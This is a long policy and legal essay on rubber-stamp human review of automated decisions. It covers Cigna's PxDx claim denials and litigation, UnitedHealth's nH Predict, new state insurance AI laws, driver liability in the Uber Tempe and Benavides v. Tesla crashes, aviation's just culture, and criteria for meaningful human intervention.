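Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received one of these denials after a blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill because it considered the test unnecessary. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. This appeal shows that a doctor can look at an individual case and still decide it badly. An independent reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test.

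Few patients persist for that long. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5 per cent would appeal a PxDx denial.

### Where the 1.2 seconds come from

ProPublica and its reporting partner, The Capitol Forum, found that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. ProPublica attributes the average to Cigna's documents but does not explain the calculation. It may come from dividing the time spent on each batch by the number of claims in it, or from software logs of when doctors opened and closed cases. The former doctor's description implies about a fifth of a second per claim.

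According to Cigna's monthly scorecards, the medical director who signed van Terheyden's letter had 121,000 PxDx cases in the first two months of 2022. If she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than ten seconds for each case. At 1.2 seconds each, the cases would have taken her about 40 hours. Former Cigna doctors said the scorecards counted denials, and Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

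If the scorecards are right, the exact average time matters little, because even ten seconds would be too short to read a medical record. It matters more if the doctor only had to check a few codes against a policy, as Cigna maintains.

### Cigna's account

In its public reply, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as code-matching software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". The company said it used PxDx for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D screenings, and only after patients had received them, so denials affected payment but never care. Cigna added that most patients paid nothing extra, because providers in its network should not bill them for a refused claim.

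These points limit the harm, but a patient outside the network can still face a bill of several hundred dollars. Cigna also points out that a provider can resubmit a refused claim with an updated diagnosis code. That helps if the first code was wrong, but it also suggests that the result depended more on the code than on the patient.

Cigna said that it created PxDx to speed up payment. This is plausible for claims that match the list, but it does not explain every addition to the list. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage. It was then paying for the test without any review, so adding it could not speed up payment. Officials estimated that the change would lead to more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. They acknowledged that it would "create a negative customer experience" and added the test.

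Cigna's fullest description of what its doctors did is in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed in a lawsuit over PxDx. Cigna's lawyers wrote that medical directors saw the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information" submitted with the claim, and could approve the denial if they agreed with it. The lawyers did not mention the patient's medical record. They called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give another. Two former Cigna doctors had told ProPublica that the claims lacked even basic details such as the patient's race and gender.

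Cigna's best argument is that it had already applied medical expertise when it wrote its coverage policies. If a policy covers a chemical peel only for certain diagnoses, a doctor may need just a moment to see that the claim lists none of them. But then the doctor only repeats the software's comparison, and the legal requirement to involve a doctor achieves nothing. A state could let software refuse such simple claims openly, but California has not.

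### What survived in Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

Suzanne Kisting-Leung sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023, and other customers joined her. In their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024), six plaintiffs alleged that Cigna's policies promised a decision by a medical director, but that medical directors did not review claims. Cigna (2024) asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that PxDx only checked whether a patient's plan covered the treatment.

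Judge Dale Drozd granted part of Cigna's request to dismiss the case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The plans promised that a medical director would determine medical necessity, and Cigna had argued that it kept this promise because doctors operated the software. Drozd held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" contradicted the plain language of the plans, even if Cigna had discretion to interpret them.

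Drozd applied the same reasoning to California's statute. The plaintiffs alleged that the algorithm denied the requests and that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each could not even oversee it. Because Drozd had to assume at this stage that the allegations about the review were true, he decided that a signature alone would not satisfy the plans or the statute, but did not decide whether Cigna's doctors had done more than sign.

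Cigna also argued that federal law overrode the claim under California law. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), which governs employee benefit plans, overrides most state laws relating to those plans, but not those that regulate insurance. Drozd held that the doctor requirement regulates insurance because it changes what insurers can sell. Californians can no longer choose a policy with a lower premium that lets a program make the decisions. He added that insurers will probably pay more claims if a doctor has to review them, which fits Cigna's estimate for the nerve test.

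All six plaintiffs lost their claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that covered their treatment. Two other claims survived, each for only some of the plaintiffs:

- Samantha Dababneh, Randall Rentsch and Abdulhussein Abbas could continue to argue that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members under ERISA.
- Dababneh and Abbas could also continue under California's Unfair Competition Law, relying on the state's doctor requirement.

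Both claims concern who made the decision, so the plaintiffs might win an order changing Cigna's process without proving that Cigna should have paid for their treatment.

The other three, including Kisting-Leung, could not pursue these claims because they had no evidence that Cigna had used PxDx on them. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial generates a separate letter, and that no such letters existed for these three. The plaintiffs suspected that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx but, like Uber's drivers in 2021, they had no internal records to prove it.

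According to the complaint, Rentsch, by contrast, received a letter in 2016 that did mention PxDx, so the judge ruled that he had waited too long to sue under California law. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied having sent the letter he described. A patient may therefore need a letter to show that Cigna used PxDx, but receiving it can start the time limit for suing.

In the same answer, Cigna again denied that PxDx is an algorithm but admitted that it had used the "PxDx claim review process" to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. That admission may help the plaintiffs. Cigna says the process includes the medical director's review, so the central dispute is over what that review involved.

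Abbas left the case by agreement in August 2026 (*Minute Order*, 2026). That leaves Dababneh and Rentsch, and only Dababneh still has a claim under California law. By 24 August, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The parties proposed a 29 October deadline for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a wider class of patients, and the existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. They are sharing much of the evidence with a similar case in Connecticut, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*. That evidence should establish what the doctors saw and how long they took, which no court has yet decided.

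### UnitedHealth's targets

A case against UnitedHealth, another large insurer, concerns staff who may have had time to study each patient. It involves Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's health insurance for older Americans. A program called nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home, by comparing them with earlier patients. The estates of patients whose coverage UnitedHealth ended sued for breach of contract, unjust enrichment and insurance bad faith, among other claims, according to Georgetown Law's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*.

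The plaintiffs allege that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the program's prediction and disciplined those who did not. If the target applied to each patient, a prediction of 20 days would leave a margin of less than five hours. If it applied to an average, an employee could give one patient more time only by giving another less. In either case, an employee who read every record and concluded that a patient needed another week would still have a strong reason to follow the program.

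UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions and says the tool helps staff and families plan care. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. He let the contract claims proceed, partly because UnitedHealth had promised in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. As in the Cigna case, the plaintiffs can rely on what the insurer told them about who would decide.

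If the allegation is true, a longer review would not solve the problem, because the pressure on employees comes from what happens to them if they disagree with the machine's output. Cigna's scorecards, by contrast, tracked how many cases each doctor handled.

### What the new laws regulate

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. It covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" that insurers use to review medical necessity, so it applies even if an insurer says its software isn't an algorithm. The tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A qualified clinician must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances.

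The older California rule specifies who must decide, and SB 1120 also requires that person to consider certain information. Even as Cigna describes it, a PxDx review would probably have difficulty meeting this standard, because a few codes reveal little about a patient's history. Van Terheyden's bone pain suggests that this history can be "applicable" even to a simple test, though Cigna could argue otherwise.

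Maryland's HB 820 of 2025 resembles California's act. Nebraska's LB 77 forbids insurers to refuse care *solely* on the basis of artificial intelligence, so an insurer could argue that any signature is enough. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, responds most directly to batch denials by requiring a medical director to review each denial individually, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

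Texas's SB 815 forbids insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly". Read broadly, the law would bar software that selects claims for a doctor to refuse. An insurer would answer that the software only makes a recommendation and the doctor makes the whole decision, as Cigna argued in California. But the Texas insurance commissioner can inspect how reviewers use such systems, and an inspector could check the insurer's answer against the reviewers' records.

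The federal government has its own rule on denials in a Medicare pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), which began in six states in January 2026. Technology companies use AI and other tools to screen requests for selected treatments, such as skin substitutes and certain knee operations, before Medicare pays. Software may help approve a request, but only a licensed clinician may decide that a request does not meet Medicare's criteria.

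| Rule | Who must make a refusal | What the review must include |
|---|---|---|
| California, older rule | A competent licensed clinician | Nothing specific |
| California, SB 1120 | A competent licensed clinician | The provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances |
| Arizona, HB 2175 | A medical director | Individual review and independent judgment |
| Texas, SB 815 | A person, with no automated system deciding even partly | Nothing specific |
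| WISeR | A licensed clinician | Medicare's coverage criteria |

None of these rules sets a minimum time for the review. California's deadlines limit how long an insurer may take, to protect patients from delay. A minimum would be easy to enforce from computer logs, but a doctor could leave each file open for the required time without reading it. Rules about content are harder to satisfy with a token review, as long as regulators compare a sample of denials with the patients' records.

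The state laws also do not cover many patients. Large employers often pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire a company such as Cigna only to administer the plan. Because of ERISA, state insurance law generally does not apply to these plans, so their members must rely on federal law and on the plan's terms about who decides claims.

Medicare insures the patients in WISeR directly, but the companies that run the program earn a share of the money Medicare saves when they prevent care they judge wasteful. The clinicians who refuse care work for those companies. Medicare adjusts the payments for quality and audits the decisions, and the audits will have to show whether the clinicians reject the software's suggestions when a patient's records give them reason to.

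## Drivers who supervise automated cars: liability without control

The lawsuits over Cigna's batch denials are against the company, not the doctors who signed the denials. By contrast, when an automated car kills someone, the person in the driver's seat may face criminal charges even though the car was driving.

Wagner's first of three examples of quasi-automation is the automated car. The car steers, accelerates and brakes, and the human must take over if something goes wrong, but the law generally treats the human as the driver throughout. How closely the human must watch depends on the system. Engineers class Tesla's Autopilot as Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5, so the driver must watch the road constantly and be ready to act at any moment. At Level 3, drivers may look away until the car signals them to take over.

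Quasi-automation describes drivers less well than clerks, because drivers don't usually confirm what the car is about to do. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a closer case, a feature Tesla proposed in 2015 in which the car would change lanes by itself only after the driver approved the manoeuvre with the indicator. A driver who taps the indicator without checking the mirror has rubber-stamped the lane change, and will probably be held responsible if the car hits a motorcycle.

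### How long a driver needs to take over

Wagner cited studies from 2014 to 2017 in which people needed about 10 seconds to regain basic control of an automated car, and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 280 metres in 10 seconds and roughly a kilometre in 35 seconds. Wagner doubted that a driver could help much in an emergency, and suggested that drivers are there to reassure the public and to provide someone to hold liable.

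Later research found shorter times for the first reaction. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter, Varotto and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took just under three seconds on average to start steering or braking, and longer if they were holding a device. These results are consistent with the older ones, because a driver can grab the wheel in three seconds without yet knowing what is in the next lane. A UN regulation on automated lane-keeping, in force since 2021, normally gives drivers 10 seconds to respond before the car starts braking to a stop.

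Takeover times matter most at Level 3, where drivers may stop watching. A Level 2 driver who is watching properly doesn't need time to work out what is happening, but people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. Elish cites research showing that pilots generally become less aware of their situation as automation increases, and that their skills fade. Most car owners also lack the training that pilots have. Wagner adds that drivers cannot easily predict a car's mistakes. People tend to crash because their attention lapses, while automated cars tend to misidentify what their sensors detect.

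### Binary liability, moral crumple zones and agency laundering

Suppose a delivery company's automated van signals its driver to take control two seconds before it hits a cyclist, and the driver fails to brake in time. Scholars have described three things that can go wrong afterwards.

Under what Wagner calls binary liability, either a human or a machine must be at fault. If the law treats the driver as having been in control, a court may convict him without examining why the company's software gave him only two seconds. Wagner wants courts to examine both the driver and the software, and argues that people with little control should not carry heavy liability. Wagner also wants the law to make organisations change the procedures that led to the harm as well as pay for it.

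This is too sweeping as a description of the law, because civil courts often divide fault between several parties. The criticism fits criminal trials better, and it also fits Article 22 of the GDPR, under which a decision is either solely automated or not.

Elish is concerned with how people assign blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation. In the van example, this happens if newspapers report that a careless driver killed a cyclist and barely mention the software.

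One of Elish's main cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots responded wrongly. American news reports focused on their mistakes. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus had known about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

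Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no way of knowing about the malfunction except from patients who felt pain. Operators are more likely to be blamed when an accident makes headlines at once and they could see that something was wrong.

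Elish writes about perceptions of blame, not legal liability, though the two can affect each other. People who believe an accident was their own fault may never use their legal rights.

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, describe something an organisation does wrong. In their main example, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject but doesn't want to face its teachers' anger. He appoints a committee whose members he knows will vote to abolish it, and tells the teachers that the committee decided. An organisation launders its agency in this way if it meets five conditions:

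1. It is morally responsible for some area of activity.
2. It makes sure that another person, process or machine helps to cause what happens there.
3. It implies that this person, process or machine has some relevant quality, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. It thereby obscures how much it caused itself.
5. As a result, it fails to account properly for what happened.

Delegating a decision is not enough to count as agency laundering. If the head of department appoints the same committee because he believes in democratic government, and says so, he has to explain only why he appointed it. The van company would launder its agency if it avoided explaining the two-second warning by telling the cyclist's family that a trained driver had been in charge. Rubel and colleagues say that organisations can launder their agency through humans just as well as through machines. They leave open whether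 an organisation can do so by accident.

The three problems can occur separately. A legislature can leave a gap in the law without anyone meaning to shift blame. A court can divide the fault carefully while the public keeps blaming the driver. A company can mislead a victim's family even where the law would make it pay. The problems also need different remedies, because a better liability rule won't necessarily change news coverage or make a company explain itself.

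### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, a safety driver employed to watch the system and intervene, was behind the wheel. Within days the local police chief, Sylvia Moir, said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that she would not rule out charges against Vasquez.

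The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, published its findings in November 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each change made her path harder to predict. Uber had also programmed the car to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, to avoid unnecessary braking. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before it hit her.

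Nobody could have responded to that alert. Uber was relying on Vasquez to notice the danger without prompting, at any point in a long and mostly uneventful drive. According to Elish, Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It found that she had been looking at her personal phone, which was streaming a television show. Her lawyers later said that she had only been listening to the show and was reading messages on a work phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

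The investigators also criticised Uber for assessing its risks inadequately and doing too little to counter the complacency that automation produces. The company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, and managers rarely checked the recordings that showed what drivers were doing.

The criminal cases were much more one-sided. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Because she pleaded guilty, no trial examined how far Uber's choices had contributed to Herzberg's death.

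Vasquez is often cited as a moral crumple zone, and she was the only person convicted. But Elish defines the term as blame *misattributed* to someone with limited control, and much of the blame placed on Vasquez was accurate. If the police chief and the prosecutors made a mistake, it was leaving Uber out. It is harder to say whether Uber laundered its agency. The company put Vasquez in the car and implied that she made it safe, but the NTSB obtained and published an account of the company's decisions, so her presence did not hide those decisions permanently.

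### Benavides v. Tesla

In a Florida case, the driver bore only part of the blame. *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out facts that were mostly undisputed before trial. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot limited the speed to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph while the car continued to steer. He dropped his phone, bent down to find it, drove through a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing nearby, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

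The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not brake or sound an alarm. Just over a minute before the crash, it had displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while McGee was pressing the accelerator. It showed another alert when Autopilot shut itself off, 1.65 seconds before the impact.

Tesla also had evidence that McGee did not pay attention. In three months of ownership he had collected 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He would often pull over, shift into Park and back into Drive, and carry on with Autopilot. He had already had one strikeout on the day of the crash. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. According to its manual, the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let him use it on a rural road with a junction.

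Before McGee bought the car, Tesla released a video stating that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". There is no evidence that McGee saw it. Tesla meant the statement as praise for the car, but it describes the driver's role much as Wagner does.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay a further $200 million as punishment. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the victims. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla called the verdict wrong and accused the plaintiffs of blaming the car when the driver had "admitted and accepted responsibility" from the first day.

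In its reply, Tesla treats McGee's admission as if it settled whether the company was also responsible. Wagner criticises this binary reasoning, and the jury rejected it. The reply also comes close to agency laundering, since Tesla points to the driver when asked about the design. But Tesla defended its design at length in court as well, so it did give an account, even if the jury found it unconvincing.

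The result might have been very different if McGee had been the one hurt. In most American states, a driver who is 67 per cent responsible recovers nothing from the manufacturer. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. Marquette University Law School reports that Tesla won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. So even though the law divides the fault, in many cases the driver or his family bears the whole loss.

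In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeal court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The appeal was still pending that month, according to a U.S. Chamber of Commerce case page (2026).

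Part of the appeal concerns how the driver's share of the blame affects the punitive damages. Florida law generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. Bloom calculated the limit from the full $129 million. Tesla's supporters would calculate it from the company's share, which would cap the punitive damages at about $128 million. Michigan Public (2025) reports a similar dispute over a pretrial agreement between the two sides. If Tesla's side is right, every percentage point of blame that a jury assigns to a driver reduces both the compensation the manufacturer owes and the cap on its punitive damages.

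### The case for holding the driver responsible

McGee had far more control than a clerk given an unexplained score. He knew the car would not stop for stop signs and that he had to. He had chosen to use Autopilot, to speed and to reach for the phone. He admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, which is about 11 seconds at 62 mph. Both sides agreed he could have avoided the crash or made it less severe if he had been doing what a Level 2 driver must do.

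People on the roadside also depend on drivers behaving as if the car might fail. If the law excused anyone who had trusted the automation, drivers would have less reason to watch the road. And a driver can override the automation altogether. In a fatal crash in Texas, the NTSB found that a Tesla driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. It would make little sense to say that this driver merely went along with the machine.

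Business groups go further in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which asks the appeal court to reverse the verdict. They argue that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs said Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, used a camera to watch the driver, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. None of these was standard at the time, and the last might have made cars brake for hazards that did not exist. The groups also warn that a company may leave out a safety feature if adding it means having to add several more. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeal court had already refused to allow punitive damages over another Autopilot crash, partly because the system met industry standards.

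The point about incentives is serious, because driver assistance can save lives. But the brief says that McGee "overrode every safety feature", although the two sides disputed before the trial whether pressing the accelerator had disabled emergency braking. The brief also treats his conduct as a surprise, although Tesla had recorded 23 strikeouts. Blocking Autopilot on a rural road would not have required the car to recognise any hazard.

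The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that McGee might have dropped his phone and crashed even without Autopilot. This weakens the case against Tesla, but the jury only had to decide whether Tesla's choices contributed to the crash, not whether they were its sole cause. The evidence about McGee strongly supports holding him responsible, but it is a much weaker reason to clear everyone else.

### Britain's "user-in-charge"

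Unlike the law under which Vasquez was convicted, the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 generally protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how the car drives while an authorised self-driving feature is driving. During that time, the person is legally a "user-in-charge" instead of a driver. The government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it. If the car runs a red light while driving itself, the regulator can fine the company that obtained the authorisation, order it to make changes or withdraw the authorisation.

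The user-in-charge must still be fit to drive, and must take over if the car issues a "transition demand". The car must give her enough time to respond, and it must cope safely if she doesn't. Once that time runs out, she is responsible for the driving again. An earlier act, from 2018, requires the insurer to compensate victims when a self-driving car causes an accident. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

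The act would not have protected McGee or Vasquez. Autopilot needs constant supervision, so under the act McGee would still be an ordinary driver. Vasquez was testing a prototype that Uber knew could not yet drive safely without her. The act removes liability from people who are allowed to look away but not from those who must supervise, a job Wagner and Elish consider unrealistic. It does help supervisors somewhat by making it an offence to market a car in a way likely to confuse people into thinking it can drive itself. A jury would have to decide whether the name "Autopilot" does that.

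None of this has been fully tested. In June 2025 the government said it planned to bring the whole act into force in the second half of 2027.

### Aviation's "just culture"

Wagner prefers the approach of European aviation law. Regulation 376/2014, on reporting accidents and near misses, requires a "just culture". In such a culture, organisations do not punish pilots, controllers and other front-line staff for actions that fit their training and experience, but they do not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

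The purpose is to get information. A pilot who has misread a confusing display may be the only person who knows, and will keep quiet if she could lose her job for reporting it. If she reports it, the manufacturer can change the display before another crew makes the same mistake. The regulation restricts what employers and governments may do with such reports, but it does not override national criminal law.

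A just culture would help the driver of the delivery van, who did what anyone with his training would have done given two seconds. It probably wouldn't help McGee, who had ignored repeated warnings. Vasquez would be a closer case, because watching a phone looks like gross negligence but Uber had done little to stop its drivers from becoming complacent.

Aviation is an imperfect model. One of Elish's leading examples of the moral crumple zone is an air crash, and American rules still make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. Under the certification standards, an autopilot that hands over control with the required notice has worked correctly, even if the pilots cannot make sense of the situation they take over, so investigators may find no fault in the system except the pilot's.

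### Could either rule work for clerks and moderators?

The British approach would require the housing office to say openly whether its score is good enough to decide alone. If it is, the office would answer for the refusals, and the clerk would handle only the files the program referred to her, with enough time for each. If the score isn't good enough, the office would have to let her decide properly. This is easier to arrange in an office than in a car, because a file can wait until she is ready.

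Immunity would matter less to the clerk than to a driver, because clerks and moderators rarely face prosecution for a wrong decision. Police officers, by Wagner's account, are personally liable for mistaken searches. The applicant needs protection most, but he gains nothing from the clerk's immunity unless the office has to reconsider his case or compensate him. The 2018 act protects victims of car accidents in a similar way by making the insurer pay, but no insurer covers a wrongly refused rent application.

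Deciding when a program is good enough would also be harder outside driving. A regulator can count automated cars' collisions and compare them with those of careful human drivers. But an office that wrongly refuses an application may never find out if the applicant doesn't appeal. Moderation is harder still, because two careful people can disagree about whether a photograph of a bombing victim should stay online.

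A just culture would suit moderators better. A moderator who keeps seeing the software flag news photographs as violent has information the platform needs, but she may score worse on consistency if she leaves the photographs up. A rule that protected her when she overruled a flag for a good reason or reported a bad pattern would reduce the pressure to agree with the software. It would also protect staff like those at UnitedHealth, whose managers allegedly disciplined them for departing from a program's predictions.

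Such a rule depends on someone independent reading the reports. After an air crash, investigators who work for neither the airline nor the manufacturer examine the recorders and publish what they find. When a platform removes a photograph or an office refuses rent support, probably only the clerk's employers will read her report, and they may prefer not to act on it. Keeping the reports confidential could even hurt the applicant, because a report admitting that nobody had time to read his file is the evidence he would need to show that no human really decided.

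## Which features of a system show that the person does not decide

Wagner proposed seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation, and the Spanish and Dutch data protection authorities have since published their own lists. The lists largely agree on what a reviewer needs to really make the decision, but in most of the eight cases, courts had evidence on only one or two of these points.

### Wagner's seven criteria

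1. Time: the less time a reviewer has for the task, the more likely it is that she can only confirm the output.
2. Qualification: a reviewer who lacks the training for a task cannot recognise the machine's mistakes, which often differ from human ones.
3. Liability: if the reviewer would carry heavy legal liability for a failure, the organisation may have included her mainly to take the blame.
4. Support: some reviewers need intense concentration or see disturbing material, and they cannot keep judging well without psychological or other help.
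5. Adaptation: the more the reviewer has to adapt to the system, the less the system serves her judgment.
6. Information: she needs all the relevant information to reach the correct decision.
7. Agency: she needs the authority to change the result and should actually do so regularly. Wagner thought a reviewer who very rarely disagrees probably has too little agency.

Wagner set no thresholds for the criteria and did not rank them. An investigator can therefore use them as a list of questions, but not to reach a verdict when the answers conflict. For example, a doctor may be well trained but have only two seconds per claim.

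### What the Spanish and Dutch regulators add

*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), recommends examining the reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. Most of this overlaps with Wagner's list. As an example of too little time, the AEPD describes someone who must check 100 reports of 100 pages each in a day, or 21 pages a minute.

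The main criterion the AEPD adds to Wagner's is the reviewer's independence. An organisation that has paid a lot for a system may discourage staff from questioning it, or limit how many results they may dispute. The AEPD also asks whether the reviewer can act before the decision takes effect. For example, if a passenger is refused boarding, overturning the refusal after the flight has left is too late. Unlike Wagner, the AEPD does not treat the reviewer's legal liability as a separate sign, but it does ask whether disagreeing with the system could harm the reviewer.

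*Meaningful Human Intervention*, a March 2025 consultation draft from the Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes how an office and its software can steer a reviewer. It warns that people tend to hold on to whatever they see first. A reviewer who first reads "potential fraudster" will judge the rest of the file differently, and a red score can have the same effect. The regulator suggested including randomly chosen people whom the program had not flagged among the files under review, so that reviewers cannot assume everyone is suspicious.

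The draft also distinguishes the formal power to disagree from the practical ability to do so. In one example, a manager sees at once that a monitoring program has linked an alert to the wrong employee, but nobody has shown her how to correct it. The regulator did not specify an ideal amount of time per decision because it depends on the context.

The final guidance followed on 23 July 2025 and covers the same four areas as the draft: people, technology and design, process, and governance, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports that the guidance calls for manageable workloads, genuine authority to override the program, and monitoring that includes override rates (how often reviewers reject the output).

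### The eight cases compared

In the table, "proved" means a court or official body established the point or nobody disputed it. "Alleged" means someone asserted it without such a finding. The Austrian row describes a planned system. The row on British and Californian rules lists what those rules require, because they don't concern a particular reviewer.

| Case | Time | Qualification | Liability | Support | Adaptation | Information | Agency |
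|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's fraud team | Unknown | Alleged: fraud specialists | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Proved for one driver: an interview | Accepted for one driver, not proved for three |
| SCHUFA and TeamBank | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Alleged: bank also weighed income and debts | Proved: lenders almost always refused after a poor score |
| Austrian job advisers | Alleged: interviews would get shorter | Proved: trained to question the score | Unknown | Proved: a contact for doubtful scores | Unknown | Proved: an interview with every client | Power proved, use unknown |
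| British and Californian rules | No minimum | Required by the British draft guidance and California's privacy rules | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Required, in varying detail | Required, in varying detail |
| Border police | Alleged: seconds at the border | Unknown | Alleged: officers personally liable | Unknown | Alleged: officers search to test patterns | Proved: bookings often lack a birth date | Proved for matches overall, unknown for patterns |
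| Facebook's moderators | Alleged: a few seconds | Alleged: no legal training | Unknown | Alleged: poor working conditions | Alleged: software chose posts and checked answers | Unknown | Unknown |
| Cigna's doctors | Alleged: 1.2 seconds | Proved: doctors, specialism unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Alleged: signing in batches | Alleged: no patient files opened | Alleged: doctors only clicked |
| Drivers of automated cars | Proved: final alerts under two seconds before impact | Alleged: owners lack training | Proved: one conviction, one 67% share of fault | Proved: Uber did too little about complacency | Alleged: drivers must watch a machine that rarely fails | Proved for one driver: a clear view of the road | Proved: attentive drivers could probably have reduced the harm |

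The car cases have the most proved entries because crash investigators and courts could use data recorded by the cars. The human also had the most control in these cases. Nobody has examined Facebook's moderators or Cigna's doctors in the same way, so the best-known examples of rubber-stamping still rest largely on allegations.

A proved entry can also change on appeal. According to Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*, Uber maintains in its dispute with the Dutch regulator that a person reviewed every permanent deactivation.

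Judges looked mainly at what information the person had and whether they had the power to change the outcome. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal checked whether anyone had spoken with each driver, and the Austrian court gave weight to the interview and to the adviser's power to depart from the score. In the case about Danny Mekić's account on X, the judge asked whether anyone with authority to lift the restriction had considered the relevant data. In SCHUFA, however, the Court of Justice looked only at how closely refusals followed scores.

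Training helped the Austrian employment service in 2025, although it was not enough in 2023. Time mattered in only one of the rulings on office work, Judge Drozd's decision about Cigna. None of the courts appears to have treated a reviewer's personal liability, or the support she received, as evidence of who decided. They also paid little attention to how far reviewers had to adapt to the software. The Amsterdam judges considered two facts that are on none of the lists, Uber's privacy statement and the team's location in Kraków.

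This pattern exists partly because claimants know whether anyone spoke to them, but not how long a reviewer had their file open. Courts will probably keep relying on interviews until claimants can get logs of that time.

### A day with 240 files

Suppose the housing office gives its clerk 240 files for an eight-hour day. That leaves two minutes for each, but reading a file takes ten. The program is wrong about 24 of the applicants, and anyone who reads their files will see the mistakes. Whenever the clerk disagrees with the program, she must write a memo that takes 20 minutes.

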